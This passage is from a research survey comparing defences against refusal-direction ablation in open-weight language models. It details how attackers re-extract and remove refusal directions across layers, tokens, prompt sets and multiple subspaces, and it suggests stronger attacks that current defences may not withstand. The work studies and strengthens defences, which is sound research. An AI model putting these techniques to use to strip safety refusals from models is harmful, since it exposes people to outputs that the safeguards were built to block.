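| Refusal, answering and prefilling terms only, random prompt selection | 0.43 |
| Full INSEP | 0.05 |

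About half of the reduction therefore came from the parts of the objective that only preserve behaviour. Ordinary training to keep the model refusing, including some examples where its response starts with words of agreement, already helps a good deal against this attack. This is another reason to want a control for Extended-Refusal, whose developers also added refusal training.

In the same experiment, dropping the term that preserves ordinary answers lowered the harm score further, to 0.03, but only 59% of the model's replies were coherent.

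### How the developers obtained the direction

The Extended-Refusal, AMRA, DDO and INSEP papers all re-extracted the refusal direction from the defended model, and none of their headline results depends on an attacker who uses only the original direction. Their tests otherwise differ.

| Defence | Layers | Token position | Prompts used for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended-Refusal | All, keeping the most effective | All, keeping the most effective | Described in the method only as harmful and benign instructions |
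| AMRA | One direction computed per layer; the description of the attack doesn't name the layer used | First token after the prompt | 400 harmful and 400 harmless, then filtered |
| DDO | All, each with its own direction | Last token | 128 harmful and 128 harmless, unfiltered |
| INSEP | The most effective, found by trying each | Last token of the prompt | 300 harmful and 300 harmless |

Abu Shairah and colleagues searched most widely for a single direction, trying every layer and position, but all their candidates came from the prompt. Extended-Refusal teaches the model to give a neutral overview before it refuses, so some of the activity that produces the refusal may occur only after the reply begins. A direction estimated from the prompt could miss that activity.

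Muhamed and colleagues argue that their version of standard ablation is at least as strong as the original because it removes a separate direction at each of Llama-3's 32 layers, rather than one direction throughout. But Arditi and colleagues tested their candidate directions and kept the one that worked best, which the per-layer version does not do. If a defence corrupts the estimate at particular layers, removing one well-chosen direction may work better than removing many bad ones.

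The developers disagree about which prompts give the better estimate of the refusal direction. Truong kept only the harmful prompts that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered, arguing that these carry a clearer signal. Muhamed and colleagues left their prompts unfiltered and say that this gives the attacker a cleaner direction. They can't both be right in general, but the better choice may depend on the model, so someone testing a new defence can try both.

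More seriously, three of the four teams used the attack they report, or something close to it, while building their defence. Truong chose AMRA's settings by searching for those that preserved refusal under an attack. Muhamed and colleagues simulated standard ablation at every step of DDO's optimisation. Brugere and colleagues recomputed the difference in means throughout INSEP's training, at the same token position that their main attacks use. This is a sensible way to build a defence, but a low score under the attack used in development is weak evidence that the defence would withstand a stronger one. Tramèr and colleagues give the same warning about adversarial training.

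### What the survey of earlier tests found

Brugere and colleagues compiled one table listing defences with the attacks their developers ran, and another listing attacks with the defences they were run against. The tables show that the defences had rarely been tested against the attacks.

Among the papers on defences built against ablation, AMRA and Extended-Refusal tested only ablation attacks. ART, ReFAT and DeepRefusal each tested one ablation attack, along with prompt attacks or prefilling. None of the five papers used more than five models or compared its defence with more than four others. The survey lists no ablation attack in the original tests of Circuit Breakers, although they did include another attack on the model's internal representations. Later failures of Circuit Breakers under ablation therefore don't contradict the original results.

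Researchers had likewise tested six of the survey's seven ablation-type attacks only on models with no added defence. The seventh removes several directions, and its developers also ran it against Circuit Breakers. Tests on undefended models show that an attack can remove ordinary refusal, but not whether it would work on a model trained to resist.

Brugere and colleagues point out that a defence and an attack published in the same year have usually never been tested against each other. A developer can truthfully report that a defence withstood the best-known attack even though a stronger attack already exists that nobody has tried on it.

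The survey counts kinds of attack but ignores how thoroughly each team ran them, so Abu Shairah and colleagues' search over every layer and position counts the same as a single attempt with default settings. It also does not fully cover the field as of late 2026. DDO, whose developers tested it with several ablation attacks, appeared after the researchers had run their own evaluation. Gao and colleagues' Bait-and-Recover, another weight-editing defence, appeared at about the same time as DDO. INSEP's experiments include neither defence.

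### The two widest evaluations

Muhamed et al. and Brugere et al. both tried to fill this gap. The DDO evaluation applies increasingly demanding attacks, mainly to one model. The INSEP evaluation applies a fixed set of attacks to many combinations of model and defence.

Muhamed and colleagues arrange their attacks in three tiers. The first is standard ablation, which they run in two forms. One removes the direction from each layer's input, and the other also removes it from the attention and MLP updates. They test both forms on JailbreakBench and HarmBench and average the four results. Three automated judges score the replies, which reduces the influence of any one judge's mistakes.

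The second tier is multi-phase ablation, with up to eight rounds of re-estimation. By the last round, the attack can remove up to eight directions at each of three points in every layer, or 768 removals per token across Llama-3's 32 layers. The researchers report the round with the highest ASR and track damage to the model with MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality.

The third tier is Heretic, which searches for edits that reduce refusals while changing the model's behaviour on harmless prompts as little as possible. The researchers take the highest ASR from its 200 trials. The three tiers test different weaknesses, so a defence might withstand repeated re-estimation but fail when an automated search finds the right edit strength at each layer, or the reverse.

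DDO's results get worse as the attacks get stronger. Its ASR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 1.8% under standard ablation, 18% under Heretic and 65% under multi-phase ablation. The first two figures come from a version with one decoy unit per edited layer. The 65% comes from a version that spreads its decoys over eight groups to cope with repeated removal, and that test used one judge instead of three. A developer who releases only one version therefore can't claim the best results of both.

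The comparison between DDO and other defences was also somewhat uneven. On Llama-3, the researchers used the developers' released versions of the other defences. On the five other models, they trained those defences themselves, trying three to five settings for each, compared with 30 for DDO. Some of DDO's advantage on those models may therefore come from the extra tuning.

The claim that DDO needs 30 to 450 times less compute than trained defences applies to a single setting, so the extra settings also weaken it. One run of DDO takes about two minutes on one graphics processor, so 30 runs take an hour. Three to five runs of Circuit Breakers, the trained defence that needs the least compute, take three to five hours. DDO still takes less time, but its advantage over Circuit Breakers falls from about 30 times to between three and five times.

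Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences. Three were built against ablation (ReFAT, ART and AMRA), and three have broader aims (Circuit Breakers, latent adversarial training, and Booster, which defends against harmful fine-tuning). The researchers trained every defence themselves on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Four of the five attacks edit the model's weights: standard ablation, the self-organising-map attack, Heretic, and affine concept editing, which removes the same direction as standard ablation but adds a fixed offset. The fifth, prefilling, leaves the weights unchanged and isn't a form of ablation. But it takes little effort and is widely available, so a model that resisted ablation but failed under prefilling would offer little protection.

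The researchers summarise the results in a composite score, which multiplies three numbers: 1 minus the average harm score, the weakest of three measures of reply quality, and the share of its original MMLU score that the model keeps. On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP had an average harm score of 0.075. Its weakest quality measure was 0.936, because it refused about 6% of harmless requests, and it had no measurable loss in MMLU score. The composite is therefore about 0.925 × 0.936 × 1 = 0.87. The reported figure, 0.864, is an average over training runs. The undefended model scored 0.47.

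INSEP had the highest composite score on all eight models, averaging 0.80 compared with 0.47 for undefended models. When the researchers used the worst harm score instead of the average, INSEP still came first on seven of the eight. Circuit Breakers scored slightly higher on the other, Mistral-7B, although more than a third of the model's replies under that defence were incoherent.

This evaluation is strong because it tests every defence with the same attacks, prompts and judges. The researchers also repeated both the training and most of the attacks with different random seeds, which no earlier team had done, so INSEP's lead is unlikely to come from one lucky run.

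The main weakness of this comparison is that the other defences ran with their published settings, which often hadn't been chosen for the models tested. Circuit Breakers made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-7B, but the settings may be more to blame than the method. Brugere and colleagues tested this by trying 100 settings for each of five defences on that model. The best settings raised the composite score for Circuit Breakers from 0.46 to 0.76, still below INSEP's 0.86 with default settings. INSEP's lead on Qwen2.5-7B therefore seems real, but better settings for the other defences might have narrowed its lead on the other seven models.

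The researchers' method for choosing which layer to attack may also have weakened some attacks. For each candidate layer, they attacked the model, gave it 40 harmful prompts and counted refusals using a list of phrases, adding a penalty for changes in its behaviour on harmless prompts. In a separate check of 500 replies from a model defended with ART, the same list missed 163 evasive non-answers. Because the search could count evasion as success, it could choose a layer where the attacked model dodged the question, even if attacking another layer would have made it comply.

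Neither evaluation includes the other's defence. DDO has no composite score, and INSEP has not been tested with Muhamed and colleagues' eight rounds of re-estimation. INSEP's harm score of 0.05 and DDO's attack success rate of 1.8% under standard ablation come from different models, prompts and judges, so they don't show which defence is stronger.

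## Re-extracting the refusal direction from the defended model

Both of those low scores come from attackers who re-estimated the refusal direction on the defended model. Removing the original direction is a much easier test, and a defence can pass it without making refusal any harder to remove.

Suppose the original refusal direction is (1, 0, 0). In the defended model, the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless prompts is (3, 4, 0), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Removing the original direction leaves (0, 4, 0), which has length 4. The remaining difference is 80% as long as before, and later layers can use it to produce a refusal.

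An attacker who recomputes the difference in means on the defended model gets (3, 4, 0) and divides it by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8, 0). The whole difference lies along that vector, so subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0) leaves (0, 0, 0).

The share of the new difference that survives removing the original direction is the sine of the angle between the old and new differences. In the example, the defence turned the difference by about 53 degrees, so about 80% of it survives. A turn of 30 degrees would leave half of it, and 90 degrees would leave all of it. A developer can therefore make the original direction useless by moving the refusal signal, even if the model still depends on that signal as much as before.

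### Three linear edits that failed

While developing DDO, Muhamed and colleagues tried 14 other edits to a finished model. Three were linear, meaning they amount to multiplying activations by a fixed matrix, and all three failed on Llama-3-8B-Instruct once the attacker recomputed the refusal direction.

The simplest, Refusal Direction Rotation, turns the refusal direction by 60 degrees towards another direction. Removing the original direction would leave about 87% of the signal, but re-extraction finds the rotated direction, and the ASR was 68%. Representation Rerouting uses a small learned update to push harmful activations towards random targets. Harmful and harmless activations remained easy to separate, and the ASR was 86%. This edit shares its name with the method behind Circuit Breakers but changes the weights much less, so its failure isn't evidence against Circuit Breakers.

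The Decoy Shear Transform did worst, with an ASR of 92%. It keeps the refusal signal where it was and adds a proportional signal along other directions. In the example above, it would turn an original difference of (3, 0, 0) into (3, 4, 0) by adding 4/3 of the first number to the second.

For comparison, the first round of the researchers' multi-phase attack, which is equivalent to standard ablation, had an ASR of 73% on the undefended model under the same judge. The tests may have used different prompts, so small differences mean little, but none of the three edits clearly helped. Rotation did no better elsewhere. After the researchers tuned it for seven models, ASRs ranged from 56% to 79% on four, and it broke the output of the other three.

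The shear fails because the decoy is always proportional to the real signal. A prompt with a refusal signal of 3 ends up at (3, 4, 0), and one with a signal of 6 ends up at (6, 8, 0). Both points lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), so removing that direction deletes both the decoy and the real signal. Making the decoy larger changes the direction, but removing the new direction still deletes both.

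DDO's decoy grows roughly with the square of the refusal signal, so the prompts lie on a curve instead of a line. Suppose three harmful prompts have refusal signals of 1, 2 and 3 and decoys of 1, 4 and 9, while harmless prompts have zero for both. The difference in means is (2, 4.67). After the attacker removes this direction, the three harmful prompts have values of about 0.53, 0.26 and −0.79 along the remaining one. These values average zero, but each still differs from the harmless prompts' value, and later layers can use that difference.

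An attacker can also use a re-extracted direction to look for the defence. Each of DDO's edited MLP units reads the original refusal direction, so an attacker who knew that direction could compare it with every unit's input weights and switch off the closest matches. Muhamed and colleagues tested an attacker who has only the re-extracted direction. The decoys have made this direction almost orthogonal to the original, so the edited units should no longer stand out.

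The edited units were less well hidden than this suggests. Muhamed and colleagues give scores for one edited unit in each of four layers across three models. The edited unit had the highest score in three of these layers and the fourth highest in the other. Where it ranked first, its lead was only 4% to 48%, so the score alone wouldn't prove that a unit was artificial, but an attacker who switched off the top five units in each layer would have disabled all four. The researchers report that their attempts to undo DDO restored some compliance, but ASRs remained below the undefended model's.

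### Using one model's direction on another

Re-extraction has looked like the stronger attack so far, but in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found one case where it was stronger and another where the original direction worked better.

They compared the ordinary Llama-2-7B chat model with two copies that had further adversarial training. One copy had embedding adversarial training, which perturbs the vectors that represent the input tokens. The other had latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs the residual stream, here at the fourth layer. Both methods train a model to behave well despite the perturbation.

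For each version, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations between 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, at the last token and layer 14 of 32. They then removed a direction from every layer and token and counted refusals on 520 other harmful requests. The table shows how often each model still refused, so higher numbers mean more resistance.

| Model attacked | Own direction | Chat model's direction | LAT model's direction |
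|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 20.4% | Same as own | 10.8% |
| With embedding adversarial training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| With LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | Same as own |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about 3 to 4 percentage points either side of each figure.

For the two trained copies, the original direction is the chat model's. With that direction removed, the LAT model refused 25.8% of requests and the chat model 20.4%, so a developer who ran only this test would have concluded that LAT helped a little. With its own direction removed, the LAT model refused only 16.9%, a drop well outside sampling error. Abbas and colleagues also conclude that LAT left the model more vulnerable to removal of its own direction than the chat model was, but the evidence for this is weaker because the intervals around 16.9% and 20.4% overlap.

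The copy with embedding adversarial training shows the opposite pattern. Its own direction was the weakest of the three tried on it, leaving 38.1% of refusals, while the original direction left 24.0% and the LAT model's direction left 13.7%. Testing this model only with a re-extracted direction would have shown almost three times as many refusals as testing it with the LAT model's direction. The training may have made the model's own direction harder to estimate without making refusal depend on it any less.

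An evaluator should test the original direction, the re-extracted direction and, where available, directions from related models. The extra tests take little work. Models trained from the same starting point have activations of the same dimension and often similar internal representations, so an attacker can extract a direction from one model and remove it from another's activations.

Using the most damaging direction tried on each model also changes the ranking. With each model's own direction removed, the model with embedding adversarial training refused most often and the LAT model least often. With the most damaging direction removed, the LAT model refused most often, at 16.9% of harmful requests, followed by the model with embedding adversarial training at 13.7% and the chat model at 10.8%. With refusal rates this low, none of the three offered much protection.

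Abbas and colleagues tested the embedding-trained model's direction only on that model, so their comparison is missing two of the nine possible combinations of direction and model. Their conclusion that LAT resists directions from other models is based on only one such direction, the chat model's. They also tested only one model family, and other researchers have since used different forms of LAT.

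Abbas and colleagues suggest that the LAT model's direction works so well because LAT concentrates refusal in fewer dimensions. To measure this, they paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one and took the difference between their activations. They applied singular value decomposition to these differences, which finds the direction that accounts for the most variation, then the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on.

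In the chat model, the first of these components accounted for 49% of the variation and the second for 5%. In the model trained with embedding adversarial training, the figures were 44% and 5%. In the LAT model, they were about 54% and 20%, so the two together accounted for roughly three-quarters of the variation.

The larger a model's first component, the better that model's own direction worked against it. The embedding-trained model had the smallest first component and kept the most refusals, and the LAT model had the largest and kept the fewest. But this pattern covers only three models, and LAT's biggest change was to the second component, which a single vector can only partly capture. An evaluator testing a LAT model therefore has good reason to remove a second direction as well. The components also describe how harmful and harmless prompts differ, and much of that difference may be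 unrelated to refusal.

### Choosing the layer

An attacker can re-extract the refusal direction in many ways, and a defence might spoil the usual estimate but leave another intact. The attacker can start by estimating the direction at other layers.

Abbas and colleagues checked whether LAT had moved refusal to another layer. They estimated a direction at each layer, removed it there and counted refusals. Layer 14 remained the most effective for all three models, so in this case an attacker could use the same layer for the defended models as for the undefended one. At layers 2 to 4 of the LAT model, the attack produced unusually many invalid replies.

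The number of layers that matter varies widely between models. Muhamed and colleagues removed the refusal direction from one layer at a time. Refusals fell by more than 10% at 42 of the 48 layers in Yi-1.5-9B, 8 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and 3 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. These counts are rough because the researchers used only 16 prompts per layer, so two changed replies were enough to pass the threshold. Still, an attacker who guesses a single layer is much more likely to choose wrongly on Llama-2 than on Yi.

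Knowing the defence can help an attacker choose where to estimate the direction. On Llama-3, DDO places its decoys in layers 6 to 14, so the activations entering layer 6 contain no decoy. An attacker could estimate a direction there and remove it from every later layer. Muhamed and colleagues' standard attack doesn't test this, because it uses each layer's own estimate. This attack might still fail, since the layers that control refusal in Llama-3 start at layer 8 and the signal may look different before then. Heretic can apply one layer's direction throughout the model, so its search covers at least some attacks of this kind.

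### Choosing the token

Chat software marks the end of the user's request and the start of the reply with a few fixed tokens. Researchers usually estimate the refusal direction at the last of these. INSEP reduces the difference between harmful and harmless prompts only at that last token, so an attacker can try to estimate the direction at an earlier one.

Brugere and colleagues tested re-extraction on Llama-3.2-1B by estimating the difference in means at each of the last five positions, removing it and measuring the harm score.

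| Token position | Undefended model | INSEP, trained at the last token only |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.453 | 0.039 |
| Second to last | 0.763 | 0.128 |
| Third to last | 0.290 | 0.027 |
| Fourth to last | 0.683 | 0.093 |
| Fifth to last | 0.498 | 0.058 |

Extracting the direction one token earlier more than tripled the harm score on the INSEP model, from 0.039 to 0.128. But the attack was also stronger at that position on the undefended model, and ranking the five positions by harm score gives the same order for both models. INSEP lowered the harm score by 83% to 91% at every position, so most of its protection carried over to tokens it hadn't been trained on.

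In the undefended column, the last token was only the fourth-best position for attacking this model, and its harm score was well below the 0.763 reached one token earlier. The usual test, which uses only the last token, therefore subjects a defence to a fairly weak attack, even if the developer re-extracts the direction.

Brugere and colleagues then ran standard ablation, affine concept editing and the self-organising-map attack, letting each choose both the layer and one of the five positions. The worst harm score for INSEP was 0.328. In the main evaluation, where the same three attacks used only the last token, the highest average for this model was 0.146. Standard ablation averaged no more than 0.128 at any position, so one of the other two attacks probably produced the 0.328 score.

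INSEP still did better than the alternatives tested this way. Their worst scores were 0.795 for the undefended model, 0.776 for Circuit Breakers and 0.538 for ART.

Training INSEP on all five positions lowered its worst score to 0.133. This version needed 500 training steps instead of 150, and its results varied considerably between training runs (standard deviation 0.076). The attacker could choose only from the same five positions, so the experiment doesn't test an attacker who reads activations elsewhere, such as in the opening words of the reply.

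The composite score, which uses average harm, barely reflected the improvement. It was 0.667 for the version trained at one position and 0.671 for the version trained at five.

### Choosing the prompts

Muhamed and colleagues gave the attacker between 32 and 1,024 prompts of each kind. DDO's ASR stayed between 6% and 12% and did not keep rising as the number of prompts grew. Drawing a different sample of the same size changed the ASR by only about 1 percentage point. More prompts make the attacker's estimate less noisy, but the decoy is part of the average the attacker is estimating, so a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong vector.

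INSEP affects the estimate differently, making it depend more on which prompts are used. Brugere and colleagues split prompts into separate groups of 300 per class, estimated a direction from each group, and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was 0.99 on the undefended Llama-3.2-1B and about 0.8 on the INSEP model, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 37 degrees. INSEP also shrank the difference in means to about a tenth of its former length in the middle and later layers.

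The shorter length doesn't protect the model by itself, because an attacker scales the vector to length 1 before removing it. The similarity of 0.8 means that different attackers still find broadly the same direction on the INSEP model, since unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions would score close to 0. If the model still refuses after an attacker removes that direction, the main reason must be that refusal depends mostly on something else, not that every attacker gets a random vector.

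However, these prompts came from INSEP's own training data, and an attacker with different prompts might find a direction that the training did not cover. To test this, Brugere and colleagues estimated the direction from CatQA, a set of harmful questions that they kept out of training. The new direction separated harmful from harmless prompts somewhat better than the usual estimate, with a harmful prompt scoring higher than a harmless one 65% of the time instead of 49%. Removing this direction still gave a harm score of only 0.033, compared with 0.489 on the undefended model.

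The researchers normally take their harm-scoring prompts from CatQA too, so the prompts this attacker used to estimate the direction resembled the test prompts, which probably gave it an advantage. The result is good evidence that INSEP doesn't depend on the attacker using familiar prompts, at least for one outside collection and one small model.

### A good separator can be a poor target

The improvement from 49% to 65% raises an objection to INSEP. The defended model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so an attacker with a better formula than the difference in means might find and remove the direction that distinguishes them.

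The difference in means ignores how much activations vary within each kind of prompt. Suppose the averages for the two groups of prompts differ by 3 in one coordinate and by 1 in another. The difference in means points mostly along the first coordinate. But if the standard deviation within each group is 3 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second, the averages are one standard deviation apart in the first, where the groups overlap heavily, and five apart in the second, where they hardly overlap.

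A whitened direction corrects for this variation:

w = Σ⁻¹d

Here d is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If the two numbers in the example vary independently, this means dividing each difference by that number's variance. The result is (3/9, 1/0.04) = (0.33, 25), which points almost entirely along the second number.

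Brugere and colleagues tried both directions on Llama-3.2-1B, using the same layer, strength and prompts, and reported the strongest attack that left the model coherent. The table gives the separation as an AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher along the direction than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Model | Direction removed | AUC | Harm score after removal |
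|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Difference in means | 0.997 | 0.540 |
| Undefended | Whitened | 1.000 | 0.395 |
| INSEP | Difference in means | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| INSEP | Whitened | 0.999 | 0.036 |

Removing the whitened direction barely affected the INSEP model. The same attack raised the undefended model's harm score from 0.08 to 0.395, so the attack itself was sound. Even on the undefended model, though, the direction that better separated harmful from harmless prompts was the less effective one to remove.

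Harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject and wording, whether or not the model refuses them. Brugere and colleagues found that the whitened direction already separates the two groups at the first layer of the undefended model, before the processing that leads to a refusal. This supports their view that the direction tracks the content of the prompt.

Training four copies of the INSEP model for six times as long as usual reduced this separation but didn't remove it. The distance between the averages, relative to the spread, was 18.6 in the undefended model, 4.7 after normal training and 2.7 after the longer training. The best linear classifier still had an average AUC of 0.996. A model probably needs some of this separation to interpret requests correctly.

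This answers the claim that an ablation attack must succeed whenever the prompts remain separable. It also means that whether a classifier can separate the prompts on the defended model doesn't show whether the model resists ablation. Testing resistance requires removing the direction and checking what the model does.

However, the result covers only two formulas, and both choose a direction by how well it describes the difference between the prompts. An attacker could instead choose a direction by its effect on refusal. They could start with any vector, remove it from the model, measure how likely the model is to refuse, and use the gradient to adjust the vector so that refusal becomes less likely. Repeating this might find a direction that controls refusal but barely separates the prompts, which both formulas would miss.

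Brugere and colleagues concede that they did not test an attacker who re-optimises the direction on the defended model in this way. Their low scores against Heretic don't substitute for that test because, by their account, Heretic searches over ways of removing directions built on the difference in means, which INSEP was designed to spoil. A threat model that rules out fine-tuning would not necessarily exclude this attacker, who adjusts a single vector and doesn't change the model's weights until the search is over.

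## Removing several directions or a whole subspace

An attacker who removes the re-extracted direction and still gets refusals can remove more directions. How much this should help depends on how many directions a model uses to refuse, and researchers disagree about that.

### How many directions refusal uses

When Arditi and colleagues removed a single direction from each of 13 chat models, refusal rates fell sharply in all of them. Later studies found a more complicated structure. Labunets (2026) summarises two of them in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that refusal spans several orthogonal directions, which they describe as a cone. A cone contains every sum of positive multiples of a few basis vectors. Pan and colleagues (2025) found one dominant direction that controls refusal and weaker ones that correspond to particular safety features.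 Ablation removes both a direction and its opposite, so an attacker must remove the whole three-dimensional subspace spanned by three independent vectors to delete a cone built from them.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) also covers refusals unrelated to safety. The researchers assembled 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks. Six sets concern safety and content policy, two contain requests the model can't fulfil, two contain prompts too vague to answer, and one contains harmless prompts that models refuse by mistake. For each set, they computed a difference in means from 32 of its prompts and 32 that the model should answer.

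The 11 directions were clearly different. On Gemma-2-9B, a typical pair had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of 53 to 66 degrees), and several pairs were almost at right angles. Yet increasing the strength of any direction added to the activations made the model refuse more harmful prompts and more harmless ones, and the trade-off between the two was about the same for every direction. Their effects differed mainly in the style of refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information.

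These two findings are compatible. If 11 unit vectors all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, their average has a similarity of about 0.74 with each. Vectors that look quite different can therefore share a large component, and adding any one of them adds that component. Joad and colleagues found something similar using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features. Many kinds of refusal shared a core of features, and each kind also had some of its own.

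Removing directions revealed more of a difference than adding them. When the researchers ablated the safety direction, refusals of safety-related prompts collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts that were vague or beyond its abilities. Their main test set was balanced so that the unmodified model refused half of the prompts it should refuse. If the sets for these two categories had the same balance, removing the safety direction had little effect on refusals there. A direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusal in every category on all three models they tested.

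So these results don't show that an attacker needs to remove several directions to make an ordinary model comply with harmful requests. Removing one direction still produces most of the compliance if the attacker estimates it from suitable prompts. But a defence can change this, either by design or as a side effect. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, for example, latent adversarial training made a second direction much more prominent.

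### Varied refusals and stable rank

Labunets offers an explanation of why refusal is so concentrated in the first place. Safety training makes the first word of a refusal more likely. For a single example, the training signal pushes the final activation along

w − w̄

where w is the output vector for the refusal's first word, and w̄ is the average output vector of all words, weighted by how likely the model currently finds each one. If nearly every refusal in the training data begins with "I", then w is the same each time and the pushes mostly point the same way. Labunets checked this with real training steps on OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, a small open model. Steps towards refusals moved the middle-layer activations roughly along the refusal direction, while steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way.

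To measure the concentration, Labunets takes the activation for each harmful prompt, subtracts the average harmless activation, and stacks the results in a matrix. Singular value decomposition gives the size of this matrix along its strongest direction, σ₁, along the next strongest, σ₂, and so on. These sizes are its singular values, and the stable rank is

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Suppose two harmful prompts differ from the harmless average by (4, 1) and (4, −1). The squares add up to 16 + 16 = 32 along the first coordinate and 1 + 1 = 2 along the second, so the stable rank is 34/32, or about 1.06. If the differences were (4, 4) and (4, −4), both sums would be 32 and the stable rank would be 2. The ordinary rank is 2 in both cases, because it counts every direction with any signal, while stable rank gives little weight to weak directions.

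Labunets proves that the matrix of first words in the training data has a stable rank equal to 1 divided by the frequency of the most common word. The stable rank is 1 if all refusals begin with the same word and 16 if 16 first words are equally common. The activations vary much less than the first words can. Across seven sets of 60 prompts, the stable rank of OLMo's activation differences was only about 1 to 3.

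To test whether more variety helps, Labunets fine-tuned versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words for the refusals. Labunets compared the versions at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank rose in the middle and later layers, and removing the difference in means eliminated fewer refusals. Labunets also followed the versions with 8 and 16 openings throughout training. Ablation lowered their refusal rates by at most 55 and 37.5 percentage points respectively, a difference of seven questions out of 40.

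A second experiment left the model unchanged and varied the prompts. Labunets built nine sets of 80 harmful prompts, and the number of different words that began the reference refusals ranged from 1 to 16 across the sets. Ablation again removed slightly fewer refusals from the sets with a higher stable rank. This evidence is weaker, because choosing different prompts may also change their topics, and the model's own refusals varied much less than the reference ones.

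Abu Shairah and colleagues had a similar idea when they built Extended-Refusal, but both studies removed only one direction at a time, so neither shows whether removing several would defeat the defence. If varied refusals spread the signal over three directions, an attack on one of them will look weak, but an attack that removes all three may work as well as before the defence was added. Labunets leaves such attacks out of scope and thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence. Stable rank doesn't show whether these attacks would work either, since it measures how activations spread out and doesn't identify which directions cause the model to refuse.

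### Two ways to remove more directions

The simpler test uses the same kind of matrix, in which each column is a harmful activation minus its paired harmless one. A rank-k attack simultaneously removes the k directions with the largest singular values.

In the example with differences (4, 1) and (4, −1), the difference in means is (4, 0) because the second coordinates cancel out. After the attacker removes this direction, the prompts still have values of 1 and −1 in the second coordinate, which later layers could use to recognise them as harmful. A rank-2 attack removes both coordinates. This matters for DDO because its decoy varies from prompt to prompt.

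Multi-phase ablation adds directions one at a time and lets the model react in between. In phase t, the attacker runs the prompts through the model with all earlier directions removed and computes a new difference in means, d_t. Muhamed and colleagues then subtract whatever part of it lies along the directions already chosen, and scale the rest to length 1:

v_t = d_t − Σ_{j<t} (d_t · d̂_j) d̂_j

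d̂_t = v_t / ‖v_t‖

Here d̂_j is the direction chosen in phase j, and the sum runs over all earlier phases. The attacker removes d̂_1 to d̂_t together. Each layer has its own set of directions.

Suppose phase 1 chose d̂_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and phase 2 finds d_2 = (5, 0, 3). The dot product is 3, so the attacker subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.8, 2.4, 0) and gets v_2 = (3.2, −2.4, 3). Dividing v_2 by its length, 5, gives d̂_2 = (0.64, −0.48, 0.6), which is at right angles to d̂_1. If the subtraction leaves zero, the phase adds no direction.

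The subtraction ensures that each phase removes something new, but running the model again is the more important step. A rank-k attack computes all its directions from the defended model before removing any of them. If removing the first direction causes later layers to rely on another signal, or exposes one that a decoy had masked, only the multi-phase attack can find that signal. Each phase takes about two minutes on one graphics processor, and all eight take 15 to 20 minutes, so saving time is not a good reason for a developer to stop after one.

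### What the overlap bound guarantees

DDO has a mathematical guarantee against attacks that remove several directions from one snapshot. The guarantee limits the overlap between the removed directions and the subspace that carries refusal. When the attacker removes a whole subspace, the overlap is the cosine of the smallest angle between any direction in that subspace and any direction in the refusal subspace, so it equals 1 if the two subspaces share even one direction.

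Muhamed and colleagues split the matrix of harmful–harmless differences into the part that the decoys add and a remainder, which contains everything else, including the refusal signal. They prove that

overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σ_k − ρ)

where σ_k is the strength of the k-th strongest decoy, ρ is the size of the remainder, and ρ_R is the size of the refusal part of the remainder. These sizes are all singular values. The bound holds only if σ_k is larger than ρ and the decoys are at right angles to the whole refusal subspace.

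The proof uses the fact that a direction can be among the attacker's top k only if the matrix is large along it. A weak refusal signal can therefore turn those directions only slightly towards the refusal direction, which limits the overlap to the refusal signal divided by the k-th singular value of the full matrix. The decoys are at right angles to the refusal signal and add nothing to it, so the numerator is ρ_R. The remainder can reduce the k-th singular value by at most its own size, so the denominator is at least σ_k − ρ.

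A developer can't make every decoy strong, since strong decoys disturb the model. Suppose the squares of the decoy strengths can add up to at most 100. If k decoys are equally strong, each can then have a strength of at most 10/√k. If ρ and ρ_R are both 1, the bound weakens quickly as k rises.

| Directions removed (k) | Strength of each decoy | Upper limit on overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
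| 4 | 5 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1/1.5 = 0.67 |
| 25 | 2 | 1/1 = 1 |

At k = 25 the bound is useless, because overlap can never exceed 1. The table also assumes that the developer guessed the attacker's k correctly. A developer who spreads the budget over 16 decoys gets a bound of 0.67 even against an attacker who removes only one direction. Putting the whole budget into a single decoy lowers the bound to 0.11 against that attacker, but gives no guarantee against an attacker who removes two.

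To spread the budget, DDO needs decoys that respond differently from one another across prompts. In the basic version, every edited unit reads the same refusal direction, so all the decoys grow and shrink together and act as a single decoy, however many directions they write to. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tilt the reading direction at random for each group of units. On Llama-3-8B, the two strongest decoy signals had strengths of 158.8 and 0.17 with a single reading direction. With four tilted reading directions, the four strongest had strengths of 82.6, 5.59, 1.55 and 1.15.

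This is a real change, but the spread is still far from even. An equal split of the same budget would have given each of those four signals a strength of about 41. The decoys' stable rank is only 1.005, so they still lie almost entirely along one direction.

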